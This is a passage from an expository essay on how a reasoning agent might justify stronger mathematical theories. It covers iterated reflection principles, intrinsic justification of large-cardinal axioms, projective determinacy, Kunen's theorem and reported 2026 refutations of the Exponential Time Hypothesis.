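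If T₀ is a sound theory of arithmetic, every stage in a genuine sequence of this kind is sound, because a reflection principle for a sound theory is true. The process can go wrong when the theory also contains a truth predicate. Halbach gives an example that starts from PA plus natural-looking axioms for the truth of compound sentences, including sentences that contain the word "true". This theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. We can add the statement that all its theorems are true, then do the same for the resulting theory, and so on. Every finite stage proves only true arithmetical sentences. But the theory that combines the finite stages, like PA plus ¬Con(PA), proves that some number lacks a certain property while also proving, for each particular number, that the number has it. That is not yet a contradiction, but one more application of global reflection produces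 one.

Halbach bases his "overthinking objection" on this. If the thesis were right, someone who accepted an apparently harmless theory might thereby be committed to every sentence. Before accepting a theory, one would have to check it and every theory that reflection could lead to. He does not regard the objection as decisive. A defender can reply that the starting theory was unreasonable all along, but would then have to explain why. An agent should at least not treat the safety of the first few steps of reflection as proof that all later steps are safe.

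### What a notation can hide

Even for pure arithmetic, the meaning of "and so on" is not obvious beyond the finite stages. An algorithm must be able to recognise the axioms of each theory, so writing down the axioms of T_ω requires a program that lists the earlier stages. Logicians call such a program, or a code for it, a notation for the ordinal ω. Every infinite ordinal that has a notation has many, and the theory at that stage may depend on which one is used.

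Turing found that this freedom is very powerful. A simplified version of his trick needs only one step. Let p be a program that in fact never stops. Describe T* as the theory whose axioms are those of T plus, for each n such that p stops within n steps, the sentence "0 = 1" written n times and joined by "and". An algorithm can check whether a sentence meets this description. T proves that if p stops, T* is inconsistent, so T plus Con(T*) proves that p never stops. Since p never stops, T* has exactly the same axioms as T. So it looks as if we have settled whether p stops just by assuming that T is consistent.

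We have not learned anything this way, because Con(T*) expresses the consistency of T only under a description that already contains the question of whether p ever stops. If p did stop, T* would be inconsistent, so a person who trusts T has no reason to trust a theory that meets this description unless they already know that p never stops. Turing built the same device into notations for infinite ordinals, and showed that one can prove every true sentence of the form "no number has the checkable property P" by repeatedly adding consistency statements.

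Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount that Feferman refuted this in 1962 but proved that, with uniform reflection, every true arithmetical sentence is a theorem at some stage of a progression that starts from PA. Feferman's proof is much harder than Turing's, but it too relies on non-standard definitions of the axioms. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives a form of the theorem in which all the stages needed lie below a single ordinal smaller than ε₀.

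Repeated trust in PA is not enough by itself to learn all of arithmetic. To establish a particular sentence with the theorem, one must also pick the right notation and know that it is good, meaning that it really describes an ordinal and contains no endless descent. The truth of the sentence is built into the notation, so recognising that the notation is good can be as hard as the original question. With a bad notation, the progression may prove falsehoods.

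One might try to solve the problem by choosing one notation for every ordinal in advance, so that the choices fit together. Feferman showed that some such systems of choices lead to every arithmetical truth. But no algorithm can generate one of these systems, and none of them even has a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that...", followed by a condition in the language of arithmetic. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* notes that Feferman himself emphasised the limited epistemic significance of these results. The reflection principles help to derive the truths, but the knowledge needed to make the principles useful has to come from elsewhere.

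Brauer guards against the same trick by requiring a description of the axioms that the agent can recognise as stating what it accepts. Łełyk and Nicolai do so by letting only EA certify that something is an axiom. An agent that trusts its own theory should therefore be careful about how that theory is presented to it. If another party offers it a program and says that the program lists exactly the agent's own axioms, the agent may be in no position to know this, even if it is true.

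### The limit at Γ₀

A natural remedy is an *autonomous* progression, in which the agent may move to the stage for an ordinal only after a theory at an earlier stage has proved that the notation for that ordinal contains no endless descent. The agent then needs no outside help to recognise a good notation. PA can prove that each standard notation below ε₀ has no endless descent, so an agent that starts from PA can go through all of those stages. If each stage also adds a truth predicate for the language of the earlier ones, the new theories can prove the same for notations of larger ordinals, which allows further stages. Halbach gives Γ₀ as the limit of this process.

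Γ₀ is much larger than ε₀. Its definition starts with the function that takes an ordinal α to ω^α. The smallest ordinal this function leaves unchanged is ε₀. A second function lists in order the ordinals that the first leaves unchanged, a third lists those that the second leaves unchanged, and so on. At each infinite stage, the new function lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. If we number these functions by ordinals, beginning with 0, then Γ₀ is the smallest ordinal γ such that the function numbered γ has γ as its first value. One cannot reach Γ₀ from below using only functions whose numbers one has already reached.

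In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently identified Γ₀ as the limit of predicative mathematics. Predicativists accept the whole numbers as given, but reject any definition of a set that refers to a totality containing that set. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) describes Feferman's project as an attempt to characterise the mathematics implicit in accepting the whole numbers. On this picture, implicit commitment extends very far, but only up to Γ₀.

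The mathematician Nik Weaver challenged that boundary in 2005. The analysis allows a predicativist who has proved that a particular notation is good to accept the theory at that stage, but not to accept the general statement that whenever a notation is good, the theorems of the theory at that stage are true. With that general statement, the predicativist could prove that a notation for Γ₀ is good and go past the supposed limit. Weaver asked how someone could be justified in taking each individual step but not in accepting the general statement. He argued that predicativists who understand why the step is correct should see that it is correct in every case, and that without this understanding they have no right to take it even once. He concluded that Γ₀ is not the limit of predicative reasoning, and proposed systems he considered predicative that go well beyond it.

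Comparing the predicativist to Tait's finitist, who can handle each case on meeting it but cannot grasp the general rule, is not a very convincing defence of Γ₀. The finitist cannot formulate the rule because he lacks the concept of a function, whereas the predicativist already uses the concepts of a notation, a proof and truth at an earlier stage. A defender of Γ₀ would need a further argument to show that these concepts suffice for each step but not for the generalisation. The same goes for an artificial agent with a fixed procedure for adopting stronger theories. If it can read the procedure and has good reason to think every step is sound, it has good reason to accept all the resulting theories together, and then to add a reflection principle for the whole. Its designers could forbid that last step, but the agent's own reasons for the earlier steps would not justify stopping there.

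## Justifying an axiom from the concept it describes

An agent that adds reflection principles to ZFC can prove that ZFC is consistent, along with some stronger statements, but it gets no new axioms about which sets exist. Intrinsic justification might support more, because it draws on the concept behind a theory and not only on the axioms written down so far.

Whole numbers are the best case for justifying an axiom from the concept it describes. The argument that PA is sound because its axioms are true needed induction for a property that PA cannot express. Koellner (2008) argues in *On Reflection Principles* that the concept of a whole number justifies this step, because it justifies induction for any meaningful property, including properties that involve truth. This seems right, since an exception to induction could not be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 1.

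Gödel made a similar claim about sets in a 1947 essay, which he revised in 1964. He wrote that set theorists can add axioms that "only unfold the content of the concept of set", and he distinguished the "intrinsic necessity" of such axioms from the support an axiom may get from its consequences. His examples were the axioms for inaccessible and Mahlo cardinals, two kinds of large cardinal. In a 1966 footnote, quoted in *Intrinsic Justifications for Large-Cardinal Axioms* (McCallum 2014), he said that nobody had yet made clear whether the concept of set implies stronger large-cardinal axioms in the same sense. But the logician Hao Wang later reported that Gödel expected every axiom of this kind to follow, in the end, from the principle that no definition can capture the universe of all sets.

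Koellner interprets "intrinsic justification" in a strong sense. If the underlying conception is tenable, an intrinsic justification should be conclusive, rather than merely making the axiom more plausible. The axiom need not be obvious, since the argument for it may be long.

### Sets formed in stages

Most set theorists now take the concept in question to be the iterative conception, on which sets form in stages. Stage V₀ is empty. Each stage V_{α+1} contains every set whose members all belong to V_α, so the next five stages have 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. After infinitely many stages comes V_ω, which collects everything formed so far, then V_{ω+1}, and so on through the ordinals. The universe V consists of all the sets that appear at any stage. V is not itself a set, because every set appears after its members, and a set of all sets would be a member of itself.

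Several axioms of ZFC follow easily from this picture. If a and b have both appeared by some stage, the set {a, b} appears by the next one. If a set appears at some stage, all its subsets have appeared by then, so the set of those subsets (its power set) appears one stage later.

The picture is less clear about how far the stages go. An axiom for inaccessible cardinals gives a partial answer. A cardinal is an ordinal that measures the size of a set, and a cardinal κ is inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

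- It is larger than ω, the size of the set of whole numbers.
- If a set has fewer than κ members, so does its power set.
- No sequence of fewer than κ ordinals, each below κ, climbs all the way up to κ.

If κ is inaccessible, every axiom of ZFC holds in V_κ, so ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists if ZFC is consistent. An agent that accepts that one exists has moved to a stronger theory.

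*Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection* (Bagaria and Ternullo, 2023) sets out and criticises the argument for doing so, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Consider all the ordinals together. There are uncountably many of them, and taking power sets never leads to a size that no ordinal measures.
2. By the axiom of Replacement, if you replace each member of a set with another set, the results form a set. So no sequence whose length is an ordinal climbs through all the ordinals.
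3. The ordinals taken together therefore behave just like an inaccessible cardinal, except that they do not form a set.
4. Whatever holds of the whole universe V already holds of some stage V_κ. This is set-theoretic reflection.
5. So there is a stage V_κ whose height κ has these features, and κ is inaccessible.

One can then repeat the argument. The universe is inaccessible in height and taller than κ, so some stage has both features, which gives a second inaccessible cardinal. Koellner describes how this leads to an unending sequence of inaccessibles, then to an inaccessible cardinal with κ inaccessibles below it, and on to the Mahlo cardinals and several larger kinds. The same principle, added to the other axioms of ZFC, implies Infinity and Replacement. This supports the principle, since it suggests that people who accept ZFC may already have been relying on something like it.

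### Where the argument outruns the stages

The argument's conclusion depends on whether step 4 is read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, "whatever holds" covers statements in the ordinary language of set theory, which are only about sets. For any such statement, ZFC proves that it has the same truth value at some stage as it has in V. ZFC can therefore prove, for any finite list of its axioms, that they all hold at some stage. It can't prove this for all its infinitely many axioms, because that would imply its own consistency. As with Goodstein sequences, each case is provable but the general statement is not.

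The weak reading does not give an inaccessible cardinal. Replacement covers only sequences that a formula can define, but no sequence of fewer than κ smaller ordinals can reach an inaccessible cardinal κ, whether or not a formula defines the sequence. Getting such a cardinal requires applying set-theoretic reflection to a statement about all *classes*, which are arbitrary collections of sets, including those too large to be sets. But the iterative conception describes sets, and it does not treat the universe as a finished whole with arbitrary parts. Bagaria and Ternullo conclude that the conception alone does not seem to justify even the smallest large cardinals. They trace a sharper form of the objection to Ralf Schindler, who argued in 1994 that the weakest principle of this kind to yield large cardinals requires classes whose definitions refer to all classes. On his view, someone who sees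 no reason to believe in such classes is not justified in believing in large cardinals.

Koellner thinks both natural pictures of the universe of sets have a problem here. If the sets form a completed totality, we can say that no description captures it, but there are no further sets beyond it to serve as its classes. If the sets never form a completed totality, we can still talk about classes over a particular stage, which are the sets that appear one stage later. But it is hard to explain why any stage should resemble a universe that is never complete.

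William Tait tried to avoid the problem by building the universe from below, and McCallum develops his idea. Suppose we have built the stages up to V_α and find a statement that holds there but at no earlier stage. This statement singles out V_α. Since no description can single out the whole universe, V_α is not all of it, and we may add another stage. We can also describe the procedure as a whole, so whatever it produces is not the whole universe either, and there must be a stage at which the procedure can add nothing more.

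But other rules for adding stages have the same form. Suppose the rule is "keep going until there is a cardinal of kind K". By the same reasoning, there is a stage at which the rule no longer requires us to continue, and so there is a cardinal of kind K. Koellner points out that K could be anything, including a kind that Kenneth Kunen proved incompatible with the axiom of choice. McCallum replies that the only legitimate rules are those that rest on the impossibility of defining the universe, but concedes that some plausible principles of this sort have turned out to be inconsistent. To be safe, one needs outside evidence of consistency. This is a large concession for an agent deciding whether to adopt a stronger theory, because the concept was supposed to provide that assurance.

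### Koellner's limit

William Reinhardt had found one of the inconsistent principles by 1974. When a reflected statement concerns a particular class, we have to say what becomes of that class at a smaller stage. The obvious answer, keeping only the part that lies inside the stage, works for classes of sets but fails for classes of classes. Let A be the collection that contains, for each ordinal β, the class of all ordinals below β. In the universe, every member of A has an upper bound. At a stage V_α, however, the class of ordinals below α + 1 shrinks to the class of all ordinals in V_α, which has no upper bound there. So the statement "every member of A has an upper bound" is true of the universe and false at every stage.

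Tait proposed a repair that forbids certain negative statements about classes, such as "X is not a member of A". Koellner proved that the repaired principles are consistent if "for all classes" covers only classes of sets, provided that the first ω-Erdős cardinal exists, and that they are inconsistent if it also covers classes of classes. The first ω-Erdős cardinal is the smallest cardinal κ such that, however its finite subsets are coloured with two colours, κ has an infinite subset in which any two finite subsets of the same size have the same colour. Koellner then looked for restrictions that would allow some classes of classes but not others. A restriction tight enough to avoid contradiction again gave principles below the ω-Erdős cardinal, and slightly looser ones were inconsistent.

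He does not claim to have shown this for every form of set-theoretic reflection, since nobody has defined the idea exactly. But he regards the ω-Erdős cardinal as an apparent barrier, and challenges others to find an intrinsically justified principle that goes beyond it. All the consistent principles he examined are compatible with the axiom V = L, which keeps the universe of sets as thin as possible by admitting at each stage only subsets that a formula can define from what is already there. The principles therefore leave open many of the questions that set theorists hoped new axioms would answer.

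The inconsistency is more worrying than the weakness, because Tait's extension to higher classes was a serious attempt to work out what the concept of set implies, and only a technical proof revealed the contradiction. Koellner takes this as a reason not to be too confident that intrinsic justifications are secure.

### Principles that pass the limit

Welch's *Global Reflection Principles* (2012) proposes that some stage V_κ, together with all its subsets, closely resembles the universe together with all its classes. Each subset of V_κ can be matched with a class so that the same statements about sets hold of both. Despite the name, this principle is unrelated to global reflection, the claim that everything a theory proves is true. It implies projective determinacy, a statement about infinite games, and the existence of unboundedly many measurable Woodin cardinals, which lie far beyond Koellner's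 limit. *Absolute Infinity* defends the picture behind the principle, which goes back to Georg Cantor, as more powerful and fruitful than the view of the universe that motivates only weak principles. Bagaria and Ternullo object that Cantor's absolute infinite and the classes that come with it are additions to the iterative conception.

*A Strong Reflection Principle* (Roberts 2017) avoids Reinhardt's contradiction differently. Its principle is that whatever is true of all the sets and classes is also true of some stage V_α and a set-sized collection of classes. The classes stay whole instead of being restricted to V_α, so the trick with upper limits no longer works. If the language can also express truth for statements about sets and classes, the principle implies that there are unboundedly many 1-extendible cardinals. A cardinal κ is 1-extendible if V_κ and its subsets resemble some taller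 stage and its subsets in the same way that V_κ resembles the universe under Welch's principle.

Yet Roberts argues that this principle is not intrinsically justified, because it implies that there are classes and the iterative conception is a conception of sets, not of classes. The same argument counts against the weaker principle that leads to inaccessible cardinals. Roberts adds that the usual arguments for the weaker principle apply equally well to the stronger one and to versions known to be inconsistent.

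McCallum is more hopeful, and shows that a family of weak principles like Tait's has nearly the same structure as a family of strong principles like Roberts's. If people accept the weak principles as part of the concept of set, the similarity gives some reason to accept the strong ones too. But a small change in wording can also make a weak principle inconsistent, so similarity of form does not seem a safe guide. McCallum allows that there may instead be two defensible views of how far intrinsic justification extends, one stopping at what V = L permits and the other reaching the strong principles. In that case an agent could not decide between them by consulting the concept of set.

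Joan Bagaria's *structural reflection* removes the dependence on arbitrary classes. It states that for any definable kind of structure, such as groups, there is a stage V_α in which every structure of that kind, however large, has a counterpart of the same kind. The counterpart must fit inside the original structure so that every ordinary statement about the counterpart's elements stays true there. For groups, this is a standard theorem of logic. The principle is much stronger when the structures are complete stages of the universe, because the counterpart must then be a complete stage too. This case alone is equivalent to the existence of a supercompact cardinal, which is much larger than the ω-Erdős cardinal.

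Bagaria and Ternullo ask whether structural reflection is intrinsically justified, and answer "yes and no". The principle needs only sets and definable classes, so it meets Schindler's objection. But nothing in the iterative conception explains why structures should have small counterparts of this kind. They suggest that the principle may instead be *intrinsically plausible*, a weaker standard that they take from Charles Parsons. An axiom is intrinsically plausible if people find it true on reflection before they have an argument for it, and if it fits well with what else they accept. Bagaria and Ternullo put much weight on how well structural reflection organises the many known large cardinals. That is a real merit, but it comes from the principle's results rather than from the concept of set.

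### When the concept itself is wrong

Gottlob Frege's Basic Law V failed because the concept it described was itself faulty. The law states that the class of Fs is the same as the class of Gs exactly when every F is a G and every G is an F. It presupposes that every property has a class, though it looks like little more than an explanation of what a class is. One such property is being a class that is not a member of itself. The class of everything with that property would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, which is a contradiction. In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Maddy (1988) gives the idea that every property determines a set as an example of an assumption once thought self-evident that turned out to be false.

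*On Gödel's Philosophy of Mathematics* recounts Gödel's reply that the paradoxes are a serious problem for logic and epistemology but not for mathematics, which deals with sets of integers, sets of real numbers and so on. On the iterative conception, a set appears only after its members, so no set is a member of itself. R, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, would therefore have to contain every set, including itself, so it cannot appear at any stage.

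This is a good defence of the iterative conception, but it does not support the general method much. Basic Law V seemed to follow from Frege's concept of a class just as new axioms seem to follow from the concept of set, and only a contradiction showed that Frege's concept was faulty. Koellner's condition that the conception must be tenable excludes Frege's concept, but an agent then needs some reason to think that its own conception is tenable. Roberts quotes George Boolos making a similar point, that we can deduce axioms from the iterative conception but this does not show that sets really are as it describes.

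### Disagreement about the standard axioms

People who share a concept also disagree about what belongs to it. Heron, in *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*, reports that Geoffrey Hellman finds the power set axiom self-evident, while Solomon Feferman finds its negation self-evident. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, describe Feferman more mildly, as worried about the power set operation. Either way, the iterative conception can't easily resolve the dispute. It supports the axiom because each new stage contains *all* subsets of the one before, and someone who doubts that "all subsets of an infinite set" has a definite meaning will doubt the stages for the same reason.

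Maddy argues that mathematicians did not accept the axioms of ZFC on intrinsic grounds alone. Ernst Zermelo drew up the first list in 1908 largely to secure his proof that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty part has a first element. Cantor boldly hypothesized that an infinite set exists, and mathematicians accepted this as an axiom because analysis depends on it. Some authors adopt the axiom of Foundation, which rules out sets that contain themselves, because mathematicians have no use for such sets. Zermelo defended the axiom of choice partly as self-evident and partly as necessary for science. Some defend even Extensionality, which says that sets with the same members are identical, for its simplicity and convenience.

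Barton and colleagues note that nobody gave a full account of the iterative conception until around 1970, decades after the axioms. The conception may seem to support the axioms so well because people shaped it to fit them.

Defenders of intrinsic justification can accept the history, because people can use a concept correctly long before anyone describes it well, and the reasons that first led them to an axiom need not be the best reasons for it. Mary Tiles argues that if set theory is to be the foundation of mathematics, justifying its axioms by the mathematics that rests on them would be circular. Tait holds that accepting an axiom because it is successful would be like adding points at infinity to Euclidean space because they are useful, which replaces the space being studied instead of telling us more about it. He also worries that a successful axiom might contradict something the concept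 requires.

These replies show why one might want intrinsic justification, but not that it is available. Koellner also doubts Tait's last worry, because the analogous claim about whole numbers seems false. His example is the consistency of a certain strong set theory, an arithmetical statement that does not follow from the concept of a whole number. Its support comes from a network of theorems in set theory, and he sees no danger that accepting it will lead anyone to deny what the concept requires.

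### What a reasoner would need

To justify an axiom in this way, a reasoner needs a concept definite enough to have consequences beyond the axioms it already accepts. An agent that only checks proofs from a list of axioms has no such concept. If its designers gave it an account of what a set is, the axioms it could justify would depend on which account they chose. Barton and colleagues compare the iterative conception with several others, including a size conception on which a set is any collection that is not too large. Replacement follows directly from the size conception but is doubtful on the iterative one. The power set axiom is problematic on the size conception, though it follows directly from the iterative one.

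The reasoner must also be able to tell whether it is unfolding its concept or changing it. For whole numbers there is a reasonable test, since anyone who rejects induction for a meaningful property has to give up the idea that we can reach every number from 0. The axiom that inaccessible cardinals exist does not pass the same test. Suppose κ is the smallest inaccessible cardinal and someone believes the sets in V_κ are all the sets there are. They can agree that sets form in stages, that each stage has a successor and that every axiom of ZFC is true, and still deny that inaccessible cardinals exist. A defender will say that the stages were always supposed to go on as far as possible. That may be so, but the description above does not include it.

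In 1938, V = L seemed to Gödel to complete the axioms of set theory in a natural way. By 1964 he thought that only an axiom of the opposite kind, one that made the universe of sets as large as possible, would fit the concept of set. He may have come to understand the concept better, or he may have replaced it with a different one. Barton and colleagues find no clear method for deciding such questions. An agent without such a method could adopt either axiom and believe that it was only making its concept of set explicit.

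## Justifying an axiom by its consequences

Scientists often accept a general law because it accounts for many particular facts they already know. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that mathematicians accept axioms in much the same way. People are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of any axioms from which a logician might derive it. In a passage Heron quotes, Russell wrote that we tend to believe premises "because we can see that their consequences are true". His *regressive method* starts from statements people are already confident of and works back to axioms that imply them. Russell used it to defend his axiom of reducibility, which many logicians disliked.

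Gödel applied the idea to set theory. He held in 1947 that even an axiom with no intrinsic support could become probable through its "success", meaning its fruitfulness in consequences. Penelope Maddy went further in a 2011 book, arguing in passages quoted by Barton and colleagues that intrinsic considerations are valuable only insofar as they accompany good consequences. On her view, all basic justification may therefore be extrinsic.

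This kind of justification would suit an agent that has no concept of a set, because it requires only some of the axiom's consequences and a way to judge them.

### What counts as success

Gödel put most weight on "verifiable" consequences, which one can also prove without the new axiom, but less easily. Number theory has an example, though it involves a conjecture rather than an axiom. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis implies that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved the same result in 1937 without the hypothesis. Disproving this result would have refuted the hypothesis, so Vinogradov's theorem was some evidence for it.

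Gödel also valued axioms that make proofs shorter, but shorter proofs are weak evidence for an axiom, because almost any new axiom produces them. Let T be a consistent theory that includes PA, and let A be a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding A shortens some proofs of T's theorems by more than any computable amount. Suppose there were a computable limit on the saving. For any sentence φ, T + A proves "A or φ" in a few lines. So if T proves "A or φ", it has a proof below a length that we can calculate, and we can find out whether it does by checking every shorter proof. But T proves "A or φ" exactly when T + ¬A proves φ, so we would have an algorithm that decides what T + ¬A proves. No such algorithm exists for a consistent theory that includes PA. The same argument works with A and ¬A exchanged, so adding ¬A also shortens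 some proofs by more than any computable amount.

Settling open problems also counts in an axiom's favor, but it isn't enough. V = L, which keeps the universe of sets as thin as possible, settles a great many of them, and most set theorists reject it because they dislike its answers. Agreement between approaches developed for different reasons counts for more. Projective determinacy is the standard example of an axiom with all these merits.

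### Projective determinacy

Each set A of infinite sequences of whole numbers defines a game. Two players take turns naming a whole number, forever, and so produce a sequence. The first player wins if the sequence is in A; otherwise the second wins. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move from the moves so far. A is *determined* if one player has a strategy that wins however the other plays. Set theorists call the sequences "reals" because they correspond to the irrational numbers.

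In a game that must end after a fixed number of moves, one player always has a winning strategy. This can fail in infinite games, since the axiom of choice yields a set that is not determined. Projective determinacy (PD) is therefore restricted to sets with reasonably simple definitions, called projective sets, and is the statement that all of them are determined. These are the sets reachable from Borel sets by finitely many projections and complements. Borel sets are built from the most basic sets of reals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and projecting a set of pairs (x, y) keeps every x that is paired with some y. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that ZFC implies that all Borel sets are determined, but ZFC does not prove this even for all sets at the first level beyond them, as Maddy (1988) explains in *Believing the Axioms. II*.

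PD answers most of the classical questions about projective sets. It implies that each one has a well-defined Lebesgue measure, and that each uncountable one has a perfect subset and therefore as many members as there are reals. So no projective set is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis (CH), which states that every infinite set of reals is either countable or as large as the set of all reals. V = L implies that some fairly simple projective sets are not Lebesgue measurable, and that some fairly simple uncountable ones have no perfect subset. The axiom of choice implies that such irregular sets exist, but set theorists expected them to have no simple definition, so they counted PD's answers in its favour.

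Another result comes closer to being a successful prediction. Σ₁ is the class of projections of Borel sets, and Π₁ is the class of their complements. Σ₂ is the class of projections of Π₁ sets, Π₂ is the class of their complements, and so on. A class has the *reduction property* if we can make any two of its sets disjoint by dividing their overlap between them, with both new sets still in the class. By the 1930s mathematicians knew that Π₁ and Σ₂ have this property, while Σ₁ and Π₂ do not. In 1959 John Addison showed that if V = L, then Σ₃ and every later Σ class have it too. But many set theorists, including Gödel, expected the property to keep alternating between the Π and Σ classes, holding for Π₃, then Σ₄, and so on.

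Yiannis Moschovakis expected this for a more specific reason. He had a proof that carried a closely related property from Π₁ to Σ₂ by taking least values, and the same method worked at every later level. A matching argument with greatest values should have carried the property from Σ₂ to Π₃, but it had a gap. Moschovakis thought the argument too natural to be entirely wrong. In 1967 David Blackwell used infinite games to reprove a classical theorem about Σ₁ sets. Addison and Martin took up the method, and Moschovakis saw that determinacy would fill the gap. PD turned out to imply the alternating pattern at every level. Addison had discussed the two possible patterns in a talk about a month earlier.

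This confirmed only an expectation. ZFC does not settle which side has the property at level three, so nobody could check what PD implied by other means. The case for PD at that time depended on mathematicians' sense of what definable sets ought to be like, and Maddy quotes PD's leading supporters as denying that the axiom was self-evident.

### Results in both directions

The case became much stronger when Martin and John Steel derived PD from large cardinals in 1985. The cardinals they used involve *elementary embeddings*. Such an embedding j sends each set x to a set j(x) in some class M, so that whatever is true of x in the universe V is true of j(x) in M. If j moves anything, it moves some ordinal, and the first ordinal κ it moves is a measurable cardinal. Requiring M to contain more of V gives stronger axioms. A cardinal δ is a *Woodin cardinal* if, for every function f from the ordinals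 below δ to themselves, there is a κ below δ with two properties: f sends ordinals below κ to ordinals below κ, and there is an embedding j that first moves κ and whose M contains all of V_{j(f)(κ)}.

Martin had shown in 1970 that a measurable cardinal makes every Π₁ set determined. His proof changes the game so that one player must also name ordinals as evidence of winning as the game goes on, and loses as soon as the evidence fails. The new game is determined because that player can lose only at some finite stage. Martin then uses the measurable cardinal to turn a winning strategy for the new game into one for the original. Martin and Steel found that each further level of the hierarchy takes one more Woodin cardinal. If there are n of them with a measurable cardinal above them all, every Π_{n+1} set is determined, so infinitely many Woodin cardinals imply PD.

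In the other direction, Hugh Woodin proved that if PD holds, then for every n there is a model of ZFC with n Woodin cardinals. PD therefore implies that each theory "ZFC + there are n Woodin cardinals" is consistent, though it does not imply that V itself contains any Woodin cardinals. Steel later derived PD from the proper forcing axiom, which set theorists had introduced for unrelated purposes. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (Cheng 2026) reports that Koellner regards such connections as a compelling case for determinacy.

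Set theorists understandably take the converse results as confirmation. People first studied determinacy because of what it implied about sets of reals, and large cardinals because they extended the sequence of stages. If either idea were arbitrary, one would not expect them to match so closely. The definition of a Woodin cardinal is not independent evidence, because Woodin and Saharon Shelah arrived at it while looking for the weakest large cardinal that would make projective sets measurable. But it was surprising that large cardinals had this effect at all, and that determinacy implied the existence of models with just the cardinals needed.

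Still, the two are not independent sources of evidence. By the converse results, if the existence of some finite number of Woodin cardinals is inconsistent with ZFC, then PD is too. Everyone who has worked on determinacy without finding a contradiction has therefore also been testing those cardinals. This evidence is valuable, but it consists only of not having found a contradiction.

### What a quiet record is worth

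Suppose an agent gives the statement "T is consistent" a probability of 0.9. It also thinks that if T had a flaw, somebody would find it with a chance of 0.2 in any decade. If T is inconsistent, the chance of five decades without a discovery is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If T is consistent, it is 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that T is consistent after five quiet decades is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.33) ≈ 0.965.

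Now suppose that any flaw would be too deep for anyone to find. Five quiet decades are then certain whether or not T is consistent, and the probability stays at 0.9. An agent that thinks a flaw would be equally likely to be of either sort ends up in between:

| Quiet decades | Any flaw is findable | Half the chance is on a deep flaw | Any flaw is too deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
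| 5 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.942 | 0.900 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.947 | 0.900 |

In the third column, the agent's confidence never rises above 0.947, however long it waits. The record does little to show which column is right, because a deep flaw would leave the same record as no flaw. The agent has to judge that from how people have searched. The starting figure of 0.9 also needs a source, which formal models of confidence in unproved statements are meant to provide.

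The length of a search for a contradiction is a poor measure of its quality. theHigherGeometer (2026) passes on a report that a ChatGPT user found a 192-state Turing machine (a very simple kind of computer) that halts only if New Foundations, a set theory W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. The machine could run for years without halting, but such a blind search would reach almost no proofs of interesting length. Mathematicians who use a theory test it much better because they look where a contradiction seems likely.

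### Kunen's theorem

If large-cardinal axioms get stronger as M gets closer to V, the natural endpoint is M = V. In 1967 William Reinhardt proposed the corresponding axiom, that there is an elementary embedding of the universe into itself other than the identity. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that this contradicts the axiom of choice.

1. Let κ be the first ordinal that j moves, and let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Then j(λ) = λ.
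2. Using choice, Paul Erdős and András Hajnal had constructed a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to every countably infinite set of ordinals below λ. If X is any set of λ-many ordinals below λ, f already takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of X.
3. Since j preserves truth and does not move λ, j(f) has the same property.
4. Let X be the set of all j(α) with α below λ. By step 3, X has a countably infinite subset s for which j(f) has the value κ.
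5. Because s is countable, s = j(t) for some set t of ordinals below λ. So κ = j(f)(j(t)) = j(f(t)).
6. But no ordinal α has j(α) = κ. Ordinals below κ stay where they are, and j sends κ and everything above it past κ. This is a contradiction.

Reinhardt's axiom lasted only about four years in ZFC, but it has lasted much longer in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. McCallum (2026), in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF*, presents a proof that the axiom is inconsistent with ZF too, as are nearly all the other large cardinals that conflict with choice. If the proof is right, set theorists studied an inconsistent axiom for about 55 years before anyone found the contradiction, slightly longer than the quiet period in the example.

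Kunen's theorem also limits how far an agent can extend its trust from one axiom to the next. Reinhardt's axiom seemed the most natural continuation of a series whose weaker members still look consistent. A good record for Woodin cardinals therefore gives little assurance about much larger ones. An agent also cannot simply prefer the axiom that implies more, because an inconsistent axiom implies everything.

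### Conjectures used as assumptions

Mathematicians also rely on unproved conjectures, and one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), provided an unusual test of their judgement in late 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list. Each condition has the form "at least one of these three holds". Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^{cn} steps. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed this. For example, ETH implies that no algorithm can find a group of k mutually connected points in a large network much faster than by trying every group of k.

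In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^{O(n log log n/√log n)} steps, and this exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which one of the company's internal Claude models discovered.

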